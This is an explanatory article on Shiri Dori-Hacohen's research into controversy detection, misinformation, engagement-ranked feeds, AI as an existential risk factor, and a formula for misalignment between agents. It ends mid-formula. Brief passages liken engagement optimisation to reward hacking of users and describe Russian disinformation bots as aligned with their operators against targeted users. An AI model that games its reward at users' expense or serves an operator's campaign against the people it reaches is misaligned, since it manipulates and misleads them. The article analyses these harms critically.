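# Shiri Dori-Hacohen's Research on Misinformation and Threats to the Information Ecosystem

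## Dori-Hacohen's lab and the problem it studies

Shiri Dori-Hacohen is a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut (UConn) who studies how false, biased and deliberately divisive information spreads online, and how software might detect it. She directs the university's Reducing Information Ecosystem Threats (RIET) Lab. Her work began in information retrieval, the branch of computer science behind search engines, and moved towards AI ethics and safety. Part of that move was a paper she wrote with Benjamin Bucknall, then a research intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed that AI already in use, including the systems that rank search results and social media posts, can leave a society less able to respond to pandemics, climate change and other catastrophic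 risks.

### From detecting controversy to the RIET Lab

Dori-Hacohen studied at the University of Haifa and then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and UConn's *E-Hub Participating Faculty* page lists Google and Facebook among her past employers. Her doctoral work at Amherst started from the problem that someone who looks up a disputed topic on a search engine may never learn that it is disputed. Her dissertation, *Controversy Analysis and Detection* (Dori-Hacohen, 2017), gives the example of parents who search for information on vaccines and find plenty of supposed proof that vaccines cause autism. People who searched for "abortion" saw advertisements for helplines that anti-abortion religious groups had discreetly paid for. Readers seldom notice such slants on their own. In a 2003 study that the dissertation cites, 11.6% of users mentioned bias when they judged a website's credibility,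 while 46.1% mentioned how the site looked.

Her remedy was an alert, such as a line at the top of a web page saying that it gives one of several perspectives on a controversial topic. A program that issues such alerts must first identify controversial topics, and Dori-Hacohen took that information from Wikipedia, where the edit histories record how often contributors undo each other's changes. Her program turned a web page into a search query, retrieved the Wikipedia articles closest to it, looked up how controversial each article was, and combined those scores to decide whether the page was controversial. To build and test the program, she collected 377 web pages and 1,761 Wikipedia articles that people had labelled.

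A version that relied on human judgments of the Wikipedia articles had an F0.5 score of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. The fully automatic version did about as well, and beat earlier methods by 0.20. This was progress on a new problem, but a search engine that showed these labels to all its users would still show many wrong ones.

In 2016, while still a doctoral student, Dori-Hacohen founded the company Automated Controversy Detection (AuCoDe) to put the research to use. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave it $742,421 between 2020 and 2022 to develop a signal that would warn financial firms about controversies and disinformation. In a short position paper on the wider problem, *Restoring Healthy Online Discourse by Detecting and Reducing Controversy, Misinformation, and Toxicity* (Dori-Hacohen, Sung and colleagues, 2021), she and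 three AuCoDe colleagues argued that detecting bad information is only part of the job and that somebody has to work out what to do next. She joined UConn in August 2021. According to UConn Today's *Dori-Hacohen joining UConn School of Engineering, transitions to CSO and Chair*, she handed the chief executive post to her co-founder Julian Lustig-Gonzalez and stayed on as chief scientific officer and chair of the board.

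At UConn she set up the RIET Lab, whose listed subjects include disinformation, the erosion of trust, botnets (networks of automated accounts) and "weaponized controversy", meaning disagreement that somebody inflames on purpose. In her 2017 dissertation, she wanted to bring controversy to the reader's attention. The lab also treats controversy as something an attacker can use. A label announcing "several perspectives" could help a campaign that manufactured one of them.

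The main publications on UConn's profile page run in this order:

- **2013:** *Detecting Controversy on the Web*, with James Allan, her doctoral adviser, which posed the problem of recognising web pages on controversial topics.
- **2015:** *Automated Controversy Detection on the Web*, also with Allan, on doing so without human help.
- **2016:** *Controversy Detection in Wikipedia Using Collective Classification*, which used the tendency of linked articles to be controversial together.
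- **2017:** *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, which measured disagreement separately for each group of people, and the dissertation.
- **2021:** *Restoring Healthy Online Discourse*, and *Fairness via AI*, on reducing bias in medical information.
- **2022:** *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*.
- **2024:** *SynDy*, a way to generate artificial data for misinformation research, and a paper on bias in medical teaching materials.
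- **2025:** *Quantifying Misalignment between Agents*, which carried the measure of disagreement over to conflicts between the goals of people and AI systems, and a many-authored paper against treating human-level AI as the main goal of AI research.

The RIET Lab's news page adds two projects with outside partners, one on tools for fact-checkers and communities and one on biased health information.

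### Misinformation, disinformation and epistemic harm

Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning to deceive. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately, usually in a coordinated campaign. The Aspen Institute's *The Foundations of Disinformation and Misinformation* adds an intent to cause harm. If a propagandist invents a story about a vaccine and a worried father forwards it to his family, the propagandist is spreading disinformation and the father is spreading misinformation, even though the text is the same. Software that analyses only the text cannot separate the two cases. This is one reason to also study the accounts behind a post, which the RIET Lab planned to do with methods from cybersecurity and graph theory, the mathematics of networks.

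The information ecosystem is the set of platforms, media, people and algorithms through which a society produces, spreads and judges information. Problems in one part of it can spread through another, even when the people there mean well. For example, journalism researcher Amanda Crawford said at a campus event that reporters who try to debunk a falsehood can end up spreading it, according to The Daily Campus' *UConn panel explores psychology, journalism and algorithms behind online misinformation* (2025).

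Epistemic harm is damage to the ability of people or groups to find out what is true. A person can suffer it without believing a single falsehood, by deciding after the tenth contradictory story that no source deserves trust. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, describe a shift in this direction, from misinformation that aims to persuade towards misinformation that wears down shared standards of truth. (They use "misinformation" for deliberate campaigns too, as many writers do.)

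### How engagement ranking works

Much of the internet earns its money from advertising, and a platform can show more advertisements to people who stay longer. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace the trouble to this revenue model and to the AI that serves it, above all search engines and recommender systems. A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will respond to and selects or ranks content accordingly. Engagement is the industry's word for the responses a platform can count, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. A simplified system that maximises engagement works like this:

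1. The platform records what each user does: which posts they open, how long they linger, what they pass on.
2. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers some candidate posts. A model that has learned from the records estimates how likely this user is to respond to each one.
3. The software turns the estimates into a score and puts the highest first. A basic score is *w₁* × P(click) + *w₂* × P(comment) + *w₃* × P(share), where P stands for the estimated probability and engineers choose the weights *w*.
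4. The user scrolls and reacts. The platform adds the reactions to its records, and the next version of the model learns from them.

No step measures whether a post is true, so accuracy counts only as far as it changes what people click on, unless engineers add a separate signal for it. The fourth step also makes the process circular. A post at the top gets more views and so more chances to be clicked, and a user who sees mostly one kind of post can click on little else. The new records therefore reflect what the old model ranked highly as well as the user's tastes. Engineers can correct for some of this, for example by adding a few random posts to the feed.

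The effect is easiest to see in a hypothetical feed of three posts about a town's tap water. Each post makes ten factual claims, and a fact-checker has reviewed them all.

| Post | Predicted chance of a click | Claims that hold up | Place by clicks | Place by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's test results, with full tables | 3% | 10 of 10 | 3rd | 1st |
| A resident's photo of brown water, with a guess at the cause | 7% | 5 of 10 | 2nd | 2nd |
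| "They are poisoning us and the council knows" | 12% | 1 of 10 | 1st | 3rd |

Ranking by predicted clicks here puts the posts in reverse order of accuracy. If 1,000 people look only at the top post, the poisoning story gets about 120 clicks, while the test results would have got 30 in the top spot. Real feeds won't necessarily do this badly, since a true report of a flood may well get more clicks than any rumour.

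A platform could also multiply the chance of a click by the share of claims that are accurate. The photo then ranks first with 0.035, the test results come second with 0.030, and the poisoning story drops to last with 0.012. This demotes the worst post while still counting engagement. But accuracy is harder to estimate than clicks, which a platform can predict from what users already do. Somebody had to check thirty claims about tap water, and the people who believe the poisoning story may not accept the verdict.

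### The harms the authors attach to the loop

The 2021 and 2022 papers both attribute a series of connected harms to this kind of ranking. Both are position papers that report no new measurements, and they support some links in their account much better than others.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote that systems tuned for engagement and time spent favour emotionally charged posts, often angry ones, and encourage habits such as "doomscrolling", the compulsive reading of bad news. They likened this to reward hacking, in which an AI system collects its reward without doing the job its designers intended, except that here the reward system being exploited is the user's own. For the claim about anger they cite only the 2021 paper, which asserts it without data. Sherry Pagoto, a clinical psychologist at UConn who studies social media, made much the same point at the panel that The Daily Campus covered.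 She said that posts that provoke shock, anger or fear often get more engagement than factual ones, and so more visibility. Her agreement lends the claim some support, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the algorithm and how much from people.

Filter bubbles are an older worry, which Dori-Hacohen raised about search engines in 2017, following the journalist Eli Pariser and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A user clicks on things they agree with, the system supplies more of the same, and the user gradually stops seeing opposing views. This is somewhat in tension with the claim about anger, because a lot of what makes people angry comes from their opponents. An engagement-driven system could produce either result, depending on what a user clicks on, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

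Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are more tentative about shifted preferences, saying only that optimisation "may" change what users prefer. A recommender does well when its predictions are accurate. It can achieve this by learning a user's tastes or by changing them, since someone with narrow and fixed tastes is easier to predict. No engineer has to intend the change, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

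All of this feeds polarisation, they argue, and polarisation helps misinformation spread and gives disinformation campaigns something to exploit. Their main example is the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran information campaigns around the 2016 US election. Citing the Mueller report on Russian interference in that election, they describe how the agency used features of Facebook's feed algorithm to gather large groups of like-minded users and then gradually made them more receptive to disinformation. The new falsehoods deepen the division, which makes the next campaign easier. The case is good evidence that a hostile actor saw the feed as a tool, but it doesn't show how many people's minds the campaign changed.

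Generative AI produces deepfakes, while recommender systems only decide who sees them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry about convincing forgeries and also about the "liar's dividend", which lets a politician caught on a genuine recording dismiss it as fake because everyone knows that forgeries exist. They noted in 2022 that the successful campaigns of the time relied mostly on "cheap fakes", cruder manipulations that need no advanced AI. They expected worse to come, because campaigns that already succeeded with crude tools would be more effective with better ones.

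### What the 2021 paper proposed

In a two-page paper for a conference session that brought researchers and industry together, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues discuss remedies. They start from the "spiral of silence", in which people who expect a hostile reaction keep their views to themselves, those views then look rarer than they are, and still more people fall silent. Hate speech drives marginalised groups out of a conversation, and trolling makes nuanced discussion difficult for everyone else. If this is right, fewer people may end up speaking on a forum that removes nothing than on one with strict rules.

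The paper illustrates the point with two online communities. Parler, a social network that advertised freedom of speech, did not remove hate speech, and reporters found that it was heavily biased and contained misinformation. ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, enforces firm rules, and researchers have found that discussion there works well. According to the paper, transparent rules and enforcement also reduced toxicity and increased participation. The comparison is suggestive at best. People join ChangeMyView because they want to hear the other side, so the forum would probably be more civil than Parler under almost any rules. The evidence is also uneven, since the paper relies on news reports for Parler and academic studies for ChangeMyView.

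The paper argues that large technology companies that depend on advertising are ill equipped to deal with the problem and have reason not to, and that self-regulation does not work. The invented feed shows why this is plausible, since a platform that puts the test results first gives up three-quarters of the clicks on its top slot. Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, a communication researcher at UConn, described the same dilemma to The Daily Campus's panel, saying that encouraging critical thinking could reduce engagement. But advertising can also push companies to act. The paper cites a 2020 campaign by civil rights groups for an advertising boycott of Facebook, and it notes that Twitter had begun to attach fact-checks to posts. These facts suggest that platforms' incentives to address the problem are weak rather than absent. All four authors worked at AuCoDe, which the paper names among the companies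 fighting misinformation, so they had a commercial interest in the view that platforms need outside help.

Their most durable point may be their warning that attempts to curb false information can backfire because people perceive them as censorship. Better detection does not remove this problem and might make it worse, since a more capable system can flag more posts. Some people who spread disinformation also hold political office, which makes any correction look partisan.

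AuCoDe later drew the same accusation. *U.S. Government Gave $1 Million To AI Startup That Helped Blacklist Companies* (2023), an article in the conservative online magazine The Federalist, charged that public money had gone into AI that suppresses speech by depriving websites of advertising revenue and cutting them off from the financial system. NSF had described the project as a way for financial institutions to reduce their exposure to risk, and its award summary doesn't mention removing posts or blocking advertisements. But a bank may well reduce its exposure to a controversy by avoiding the company at the centre of it, so a tool that only issues warnings can still affect the people it warns about.

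The 2021 paper called for universities, companies, non-profits and government agencies to work together on these problems. That cooperation has since weakened badly in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *The Past, Present and Future of the US Information Integrity Field* describes a field in disarray since January 2025, when the closure of the aid agency USAID and cuts to the State Department's democracy programmes left a funding gap too large to fill. Technology companies have stalled or reversed their own efforts, and political attacks have harmed researchers.

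## How damaged public information could raise catastrophic risk

A society that can't agree on the facts may fail to contain a disaster even if it has the means. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen based their 2022 paper on this possibility. Responding to pandemics and climate change takes new laws and the cooperation of millions of people, and they argue that ranking content by engagement and synthetic media make both harder to get. Their argument doesn't depend on AI escaping human control or matching human intelligence.

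### Risks and risk factors

The paper's definitions come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, this includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship or an irreversible collapse of civilisation, because humanity would survive either one but lose most of its possible future.

An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens the response to one, without being the catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Such a war might not destroy humanity's long-term future, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop biological ones.

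Writers on AI risk often separate accidents, in which a system malfunctions, from misuse, in which someone uses it to cause harm. The researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which a system does harm by changing the environment around it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen place damaged information in this third category. For example, a feed that works exactly as its engineers intended can still leave a country more divided.

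To illustrate how a risk factor works with invented numbers, suppose that a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring over some period, and that a society facing one has a 10% chance of failing to contain it. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%. If distrust raises the chance of a failed response to 15%, the overall risk grows by half, to 0.3%, even though the virus is no more dangerous. The same distrust could also hamper the response to other hazards. If it had the same effect on a second, unrelated hazard with the same figures, it would add roughly another 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk.

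### From the feed to a failed response

The authors first argue that engagement ranking and synthetic media together damage "collective decision-making capacity." This is close to what other writers call collective sensemaking, which is how a society forms a shared picture of the facts and decides what to do.

Polarisation among voters may then carry over to their representatives, who become unwilling to compromise, so legislation on pressing dangers stalls. A poorly informed public is also more vulnerable to coordinated campaigns. These campaigns erode trust in democratic institutions, which makes it harder for those institutions to respond to any threat.

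Damaged public information could also raise catastrophic risk by affecting how ordinary people behave. Quarantines, masks and mass vaccination only work if much of the public goes along with them, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think depends on trust in the political system. Limiting climate change also depends on individual behaviour, and it requires the public and politicians to agree on what the danger is and how to reduce it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that climate disinformation often comes from those who do the most damage to the climate.

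Each link in an argument like this needs its own evidence, because each one weakens the argument. Ranking may explain only part of a country's polarisation, and polarisation may explain only part of the opposition to a climate law. Even if the law passes, the country may fail to cut its emissions.

### The other pathways in the causal graph

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew their argument as a graph, with AI on the left, its effects on society in the middle and the existential risks on the right. Arrows show what causes what, and information is only one of several pathways:

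| Effect of AI | How it could raise risk | Where the arrows lead |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged information, mainly on social media | People behave differently and political decisions get worse | Political decision-making, biological risks, environmental risks |
| Rivalry between states | An arms race uses up resources and rewards cutting corners on safety; a war encourages the use of terrible weapons | Diverted resources, unaligned human-level AI, nuclear and biological risks |
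| Surveillance of citizens | Governments gain lasting control over their populations | Stable repressive regimes |
| Corporate power | Companies lobby, and politicians fight over how to regulate them | Political decision-making |
| Cyberattack | Attackers may gain an advantage over defenders | Rivalry between states |

Two more arrows run directly from AI to a risk. One represents people using AI to design dangerous pathogens, and the other represents carbon emissions from training large models. For AI's effects on social media, the graph uses a red arrow for deliberate disinformation campaigns and a black one for unintended effects, such as filter bubbles.

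A dispute in Australia illustrates the pathway through corporate power. In February 2021 the Australian government proposed making Facebook and Google pay for the news they carried. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country before the two sides reached an agreement. The companies used their control of part of the information ecosystem to resist regulation, so the pathways overlap more than their separate rows suggest.

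The authors tentatively rank rivalry between states first among the pathways, because it acts on five of the six sources of risk they consider. They think surveillance matters less, since it leads only to repressive regimes, and they don't rank information. But counting arrows in a graph of the pathways is a rough method, because the count depends on how someone draws the graph. Splitting "social media" into search engines, feeds and deepfakes would add arrows without adding danger. The authors describe conclusions of this kind as "speculative at best".

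The text and the graph also differ on nuclear war. The text lists it with pandemics and climate change as a risk whose severity the public can directly affect. The graph has no direct arrow from social media to nuclear risk, and the paper's discussion of nuclear weapons concerns arms races and cybersecurity. The graph is probably more accurate, because a few people can order a nuclear strike without the kind of public cooperation that masking and vaccination require. Public opinion might still push leaders towards confrontation, but that would be an indirect effect.

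### What experiments on feeds have found

During the 2020 US election, a study conducted with Meta turned off Facebook's feed-ranking algorithm for some users. Turning it off had no measurable effect on their political attitudes, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right*. The result counts against a simple version of the 2022 argument, in which the algorithm keeps people polarised and turning it off would make them less so.

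A later experiment found that switching an algorithm on can have an effect even where switching it off does not. In summer 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 5,000 active US users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Some participants had been using the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

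*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* found that people who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who moved off the algorithmic feed hardly changed. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in their feeds after it was turned off. This may help explain the 2020 result, since people who had used Facebook's algorithm for years could have kept the habits and contacts it gave them. But the two studies looked at different platforms in different years, so this is only a plausible explanation.

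The X experiment supports some parts of the 2022 argument better than others. It found no change in which party people identified with, or in affective polarisation, which is how much they dislike the other party's supporters compared with their own. This fits poorly with the argument's use of polarisation to explain blocked legislation. However, Nature Asia's summary of the study reports that the algorithm showed more posts by activists and demoted traditional news outlets, which is closer to the epistemic harm that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe. The change in priorities may also matter, because a feed that alters which problems voters want solved first could weaken support for pandemic preparation without making anyone angrier or telling them anything false.

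Other researchers have changed the order of posts without the platform's cooperation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that intercepted X's "For You" feed each time a participant loaded it. Software picked out the political posts, scored them and moved them according to the participant's experimental group. As the title indicates, changing people's exposure to partisan hostility changed how they felt about the opposing party.

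This is compatible with the finding that X's own algorithm did not change affective polarisation. A chronological feed can also contain many hostile posts, so comparing the two feeds may understate the effect of the posts themselves. The experiment supports Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument by giving evidence that what people see in a feed can affect polarisation, but it is weaker evidence that engagement ranking polarised people.

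A larger project, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested alternatives to the rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, aiming to reduce polarisation while keeping people engaged. Researchers altered feeds with a browser extension and randomly assigned each participant to one of five ranking algorithms or a control group. Such studies are hard to run. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it on January 10. The extension also couldn't change feeds in phone apps, so the researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer. Even so, unaltered feeds could make up most of a participant's social media use, which would make any effect look smaller.

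All these experiments compare individuals in the same society. They can't show what happens when nearly everyone uses an algorithmic feed for ten years, and journalists and politicians learn to write for it. The long-term effect could be larger than the experiments suggest, or people might get used to the feeds and discount what they see there. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's claim is about whole societies, so even a very good seven-week trial tests only part of it.

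### Whether misinformation changes what people do

For pandemics, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the waves of misinformation and anti-vaccination conspiracy theories during COVID-19, many of them on social media. They don't cite a study that measures how many people refused a vaccine because of something they had read. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the posts led people to refuse, since someone who already distrusts the health authorities may both refuse the vaccine and look for posts that justify the decision.

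A convincing test would compare vaccination rates among similar people who did and did not see the false claims. Surveys of people's intentions are easier to run, but people don't always do what they say they will. The test would also have to separate false claims from true stories that leave a misleading impression, since a fact-checker can correct only the false claims.

Psychologists disagree about how far misinformation is a symptom of deeper problems such as mistrust and polarisation. A reading list from MediaWell, a project of the Social Science Research Council, includes one exchange on the question. Ecker and colleagues argued in 2025 that misinformation must not be ignored. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier called it a symptom in a 2026 commentary. Tay and colleagues, including Ecker, replied that it is both a symptom and a cause.

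If Altay and Mercier are right, much vaccine refusal would remain even if a platform deleted every false claim about vaccines. The risk-factor argument would still hold in a weaker form, because recommender systems might still increase mistrust. The reply by Tay and colleagues fits the 2022 paper better, since Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe polarisation and misinformation as a vicious cycle. Such a cycle is very hard to measure because each part causes the other.

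Similar doubts apply to synthetic media. MediaWell's list includes a 2026 paper by Brendan Nyhan and three co-authors called *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. As the title suggests, AI can make false content far easier to produce without making people much more likely to believe it. Forgeries can also reach people without a recommender system, and better feeds wouldn't stop those. The Daily Campus' *Artificial Intelligence poses novel social threats, researchers prepare for the worst* (2024) mentions an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden that reached voters in New Hampshire by telephone.

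Climate disinformation has also changed. According to MediaWell, it now mainly casts doubt on solutions rather than denying climate change, and it often targets policymakers directly. The 2022 argument doesn't fully cover this tactic, because a lobbyist can persuade a minister that a policy won't work without first polarising the public. The change makes damaged information seem a more important barrier to climate action, though it also suggests that recommender systems are less responsible for the damage.

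### How much the argument establishes

Many people outside the field accept the basic idea. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Trust and Safety* (2026) says that misinformation and disinformation seemingly worsen every other risk on the organisation's 2026 list. This is almost the definition of a risk factor, but the report asserts it without adding any measurement.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate any probabilities. They suggest that others could add numbers to the graph, but warn that this would be difficult and speculative. They also point out that an unlikely risk can deserve attention, because even a small reduction in the probability of an enormous loss is very valuable. That is a good reason to investigate the pathway, but it doesn't help much with choosing between pathways, because it applies to anything with a small chance of ending civilisation.

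Even if recommender systems do raise catastrophic risk, the effect may be small. In the invented example, distrust raised the chance of a failed response from 10% to 15%. If recommender systems caused only one of those five percentage points, and older problems caused the rest, they would raise the overall risk from 0.2% to 0.22%. The hypothesis would still be correct, but governments might reasonably spend their money on vaccines first.

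The paper also leaves out most of AI's benefits. The authors acknowledge this and add that AI could do a lot to help people respond to existential risks. The paper can therefore support the claim that AI raises risk in certain ways, but not that it raises risk overall. Suppose AI helped scientists cut the chance of a severe pandemic from 2% to 1%, while distrust still raised the chance of a failed response to 15%. The overall risk would be 0.15%, lower than at the start despite the damage to public information. AI may also help repair some of that damage, and researchers are already studying automated fact-checking of climate claims.

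Researchers studying AI risk have recently paid more attention to how harms interact. Some describe a "polycrisis", in which disinformation, concentrated power and other harms worsen one another until they cause a catastrophe or amount to one. To illustrate this with the invented numbers, suppose that rivalry between states raises the chance of a severe pandemic from 2% to 3%, perhaps because governments develop biological weapons. On its own, this adds 0.1 percentage points to the original 0.2% risk, just as distrust did. If both happen together, the risk is 0.03 × 0.15, or 0.45%, so they add 0.25 points, more than the 0.2 points from summing their separate effects.

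Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 paper mostly treats damaged information as something that makes an outside disaster worse. In the polycrisis argument, the accumulated damage could itself be the disaster, even without a virus or war. The 2022 paper touches on this possibility when it mentions scholars who fear a world in which truth no longer means anything. The broader polycrisis view captures feedback between harms better, but it is even harder to test because it doesn't predict one particular kind of failure. Like the 2022 paper, it is more a case for further research than an estimate of the danger.

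### Present harms and talk of extinction

Other critics worry that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Dori-Hacohen's work became part of this dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, cited her 2022 paper in an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that critics accused the institute of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of immediate problems such as racist and sexist bias. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter also cited, said that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people don't have.

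Dori-Hacohen agreed with some of the letter's points but objected to the way it used her work, according to BusinessWorld's version of the story. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She added that some very important risks are not existential and don't get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that a citation in the letter meant only that the source supported a particular sentence. He also said people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

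Two months later, Dori-Hacohen signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Its single sentence called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Her signature is consistent with the 2022 paper, which accepts that some of the risks from more advanced AI are real and deserve attention. The statement doesn't mention misinformation, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists it among the immediate risks that governments have to deal with at the same time as extinction risk. In 2025 she co-authored the paper against treating human-level AI as the main goal of AI research.

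Kayser-Bril (2026) continues the argument about distraction in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. He writes that cigarette makers responded to unwelcome evidence by asking for more research, while AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks. This criticism applies less to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen than to people who write only about future superintelligence, because the remedy for the risk they describe would be to fix today's platforms. But the word "existential" can still draw attention away from harms that occur whether or not civilisation is at stake, such as someone missing a vaccination because of a false story.

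In 2023, Dori-Hacohen also called it "pretty rich" that Elon Musk had signed a letter warning about propaganda, given reports that misinformation on Twitter had increased after he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge for access to its research data, which she said had directly affected her lab's work. "We're operating with one hand tied behind our back," she told Reuters.

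## Measuring disagreement among people and AI systems

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument about catastrophic risk depends on how divided a society is, but they don't quantify that division. Dori-Hacohen had already worked on measuring it. *Automated Controversy Detection on the Web* (Dori-Hacohen and Allan, 2015) automated the Wikipedia-based classifier from her doctoral work, which gave each web page one verdict for all readers. A single verdict can't deal with climate change, which divides the American public but hardly divides scientists, so the question became "controversial to whom?"

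### Contention within a population

In 2017, Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan, in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, proposed a measure called contention. It is the probability that two people drawn at random from a population hold conflicting stances on a topic. In the simplest version, nobody holds more than one stance and every stance conflicts with every other. The formula is then

P(c | Ω, T) = Σ (2 × |Gᵢ| × |Gⱼ|) / |Ω|²

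Here c stands for contention, T is the topic, |Ω| is the number of people in the population Ω, and |Gᵢ| is the number who hold stance *i*. The sum runs over every pair of different stances *i* and *j*. The factor of 2 accounts for the two orders in which the same two people can be drawn.

Some people have no stance on a topic because they haven't heard of it or don't care about it. In the model, they conflict with nobody, but they still count towards |Ω|, so they lower the score.

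With *k* stances, the formula's highest possible value is (*k* − 1)/*k*, reached when everyone has a stance and the groups are equal in size. For two stances, this maximum is 0.5. Jang and her co-authors divide by the maximum so that the most divided population possible always scores 1. With two stances, the result is 4 times one side's share times the other's. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, 51.9% of voters chose to leave the European Union, so contention was 4 × 0.519 × 0.481, or almost exactly 1. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain, contention was 0.16.

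With this rescaling, a population split evenly between two stances scores 1, but if one person in a million adopts a third stance, *k* rises from 2 to 3 and the score drops to 0.75. Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) warned in a companion paper, *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, that the rescaling complicates comparisons between issues with different numbers of stances.

### Scientists, voters and a dress

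To answer the question in their title, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues compared scientists with the public using Pew Research Center surveys, which had put the same 13 questions to about 2,000 US adults and 3,700 members of a large American scientific association. The two groups were divided to about the same degree on fracking and offshore drilling, but climate change and evolution were far more contentious among the public. The gap was widest on evolution, where 98% of the scientists said that humans have evolved over time, while 31% of the public said that humans have always existed in their present form. Contention on evolution was therefore at most 0.08 among the scientists and could have been as high as 0.86 among the public.

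An alert based on this model could tell a reader that the public disputes a claim but scientists don't. Such an alert would be harder to exploit than a label that only mentions "several perspectives", though someone would still have to choose which groups to name. Contention measures division, not truth, so both a successful disinformation campaign and an honest debate raise it.

How people without a stance are counted can change a result substantially. Among voters in the 2016 US presidential election, contention over the two main candidates was 0.89. It wasn't closer to 1, apparently because people who voted for other candidates counted as having no stance. Including the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who stayed at home lowered contention to 0.31, because two people drawn at random can count as disagreeing only if both voted. The probability that both voted is 0.589², or about 0.35,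 and 0.35 × 0.89 is 0.31. But someone who doesn't vote may still detest one of the candidates, so the lower figure probably understates how divided the country was.

Contention also doesn't distinguish serious disputes from silly ones. In 2015, millions of people argued over whether a dress in a viral photo was black and blue or white and gold. Contention over the dress was 0.88 in an online poll, almost the same as for the election. Jang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, importance, which is the share of the population that a topic affects. They multiply contention by importance to get a score for controversy.

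They tested this score by using it to rank Wikipedia articles and checking whether the controversial ones ranked higher. The usual measure is the chance that a ranking places a random controversial article above a random uncontroversial one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their combined score reached 0.660. An older method, which counts how often editors undo each other's work, reached 0.649, as did contention alone. Multiplying the older method's score by importance lowered its result to 0.630. Because the combined score improved so little on the older method, the model is more useful for describing controversies than for finding them.

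At least one outside researcher has used the contention formula to describe AI systems. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) audited how the AI model Delphi responded to controversial political issues in the United States, and took its measure of controversy from the formula. The audit left out importance, on the assumption that pollsters only ask about topics that matter to some degree.

### Aligned with whom?

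In AI safety, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Dori-Hacohen's group asked which people this means. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), presented at an AI safety workshop, uses the disinformation bots of Russia's Internet Research Agency as an example. The bots are closely aligned with their operators because they do what the operators want. They are misaligned with most of the American and Ukrainian users they target, though a few of those users share the operators' aims. Whether the bots are aligned therefore depends on whose aims they are compared with.

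The same is true of platforms. In a workshop paper later that year, Kierans and colleagues pointed out that Americans on the right might call Facebook's AI misaligned because it suppresses free speech, while those on the left might call it misaligned because it amplifies disinformation. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly criticizes current training methods for fitting models mainly to people's average preferences, which obscures legitimate differences between groups.

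Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) presented the full model at the AAAI conference in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. They replaced stances with goals and people with "agents", which can be humans or AI systems. They also replaced topics with "problem areas", because two agents can agree about one thing and clash over another.

| | Contention, 2017 | Misalignment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
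| Members of the population | People | People and AI systems |
| What each member holds | A stance on a topic | A goal in a problem area |
| Conflict between two members | Usually all or nothing | Any degree from 0 to 1 |
| Importance | A separate measure for the whole population | A weight for each agent in each problem area |
| Highest score | Rescaled to 1 | Not rescaled |

The misalignment score for one problem area is

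Pr(1 | A, p) = Σ c(g₁, g₂) × √(w₁ × w₂) / (|A| × (|A| − 1))

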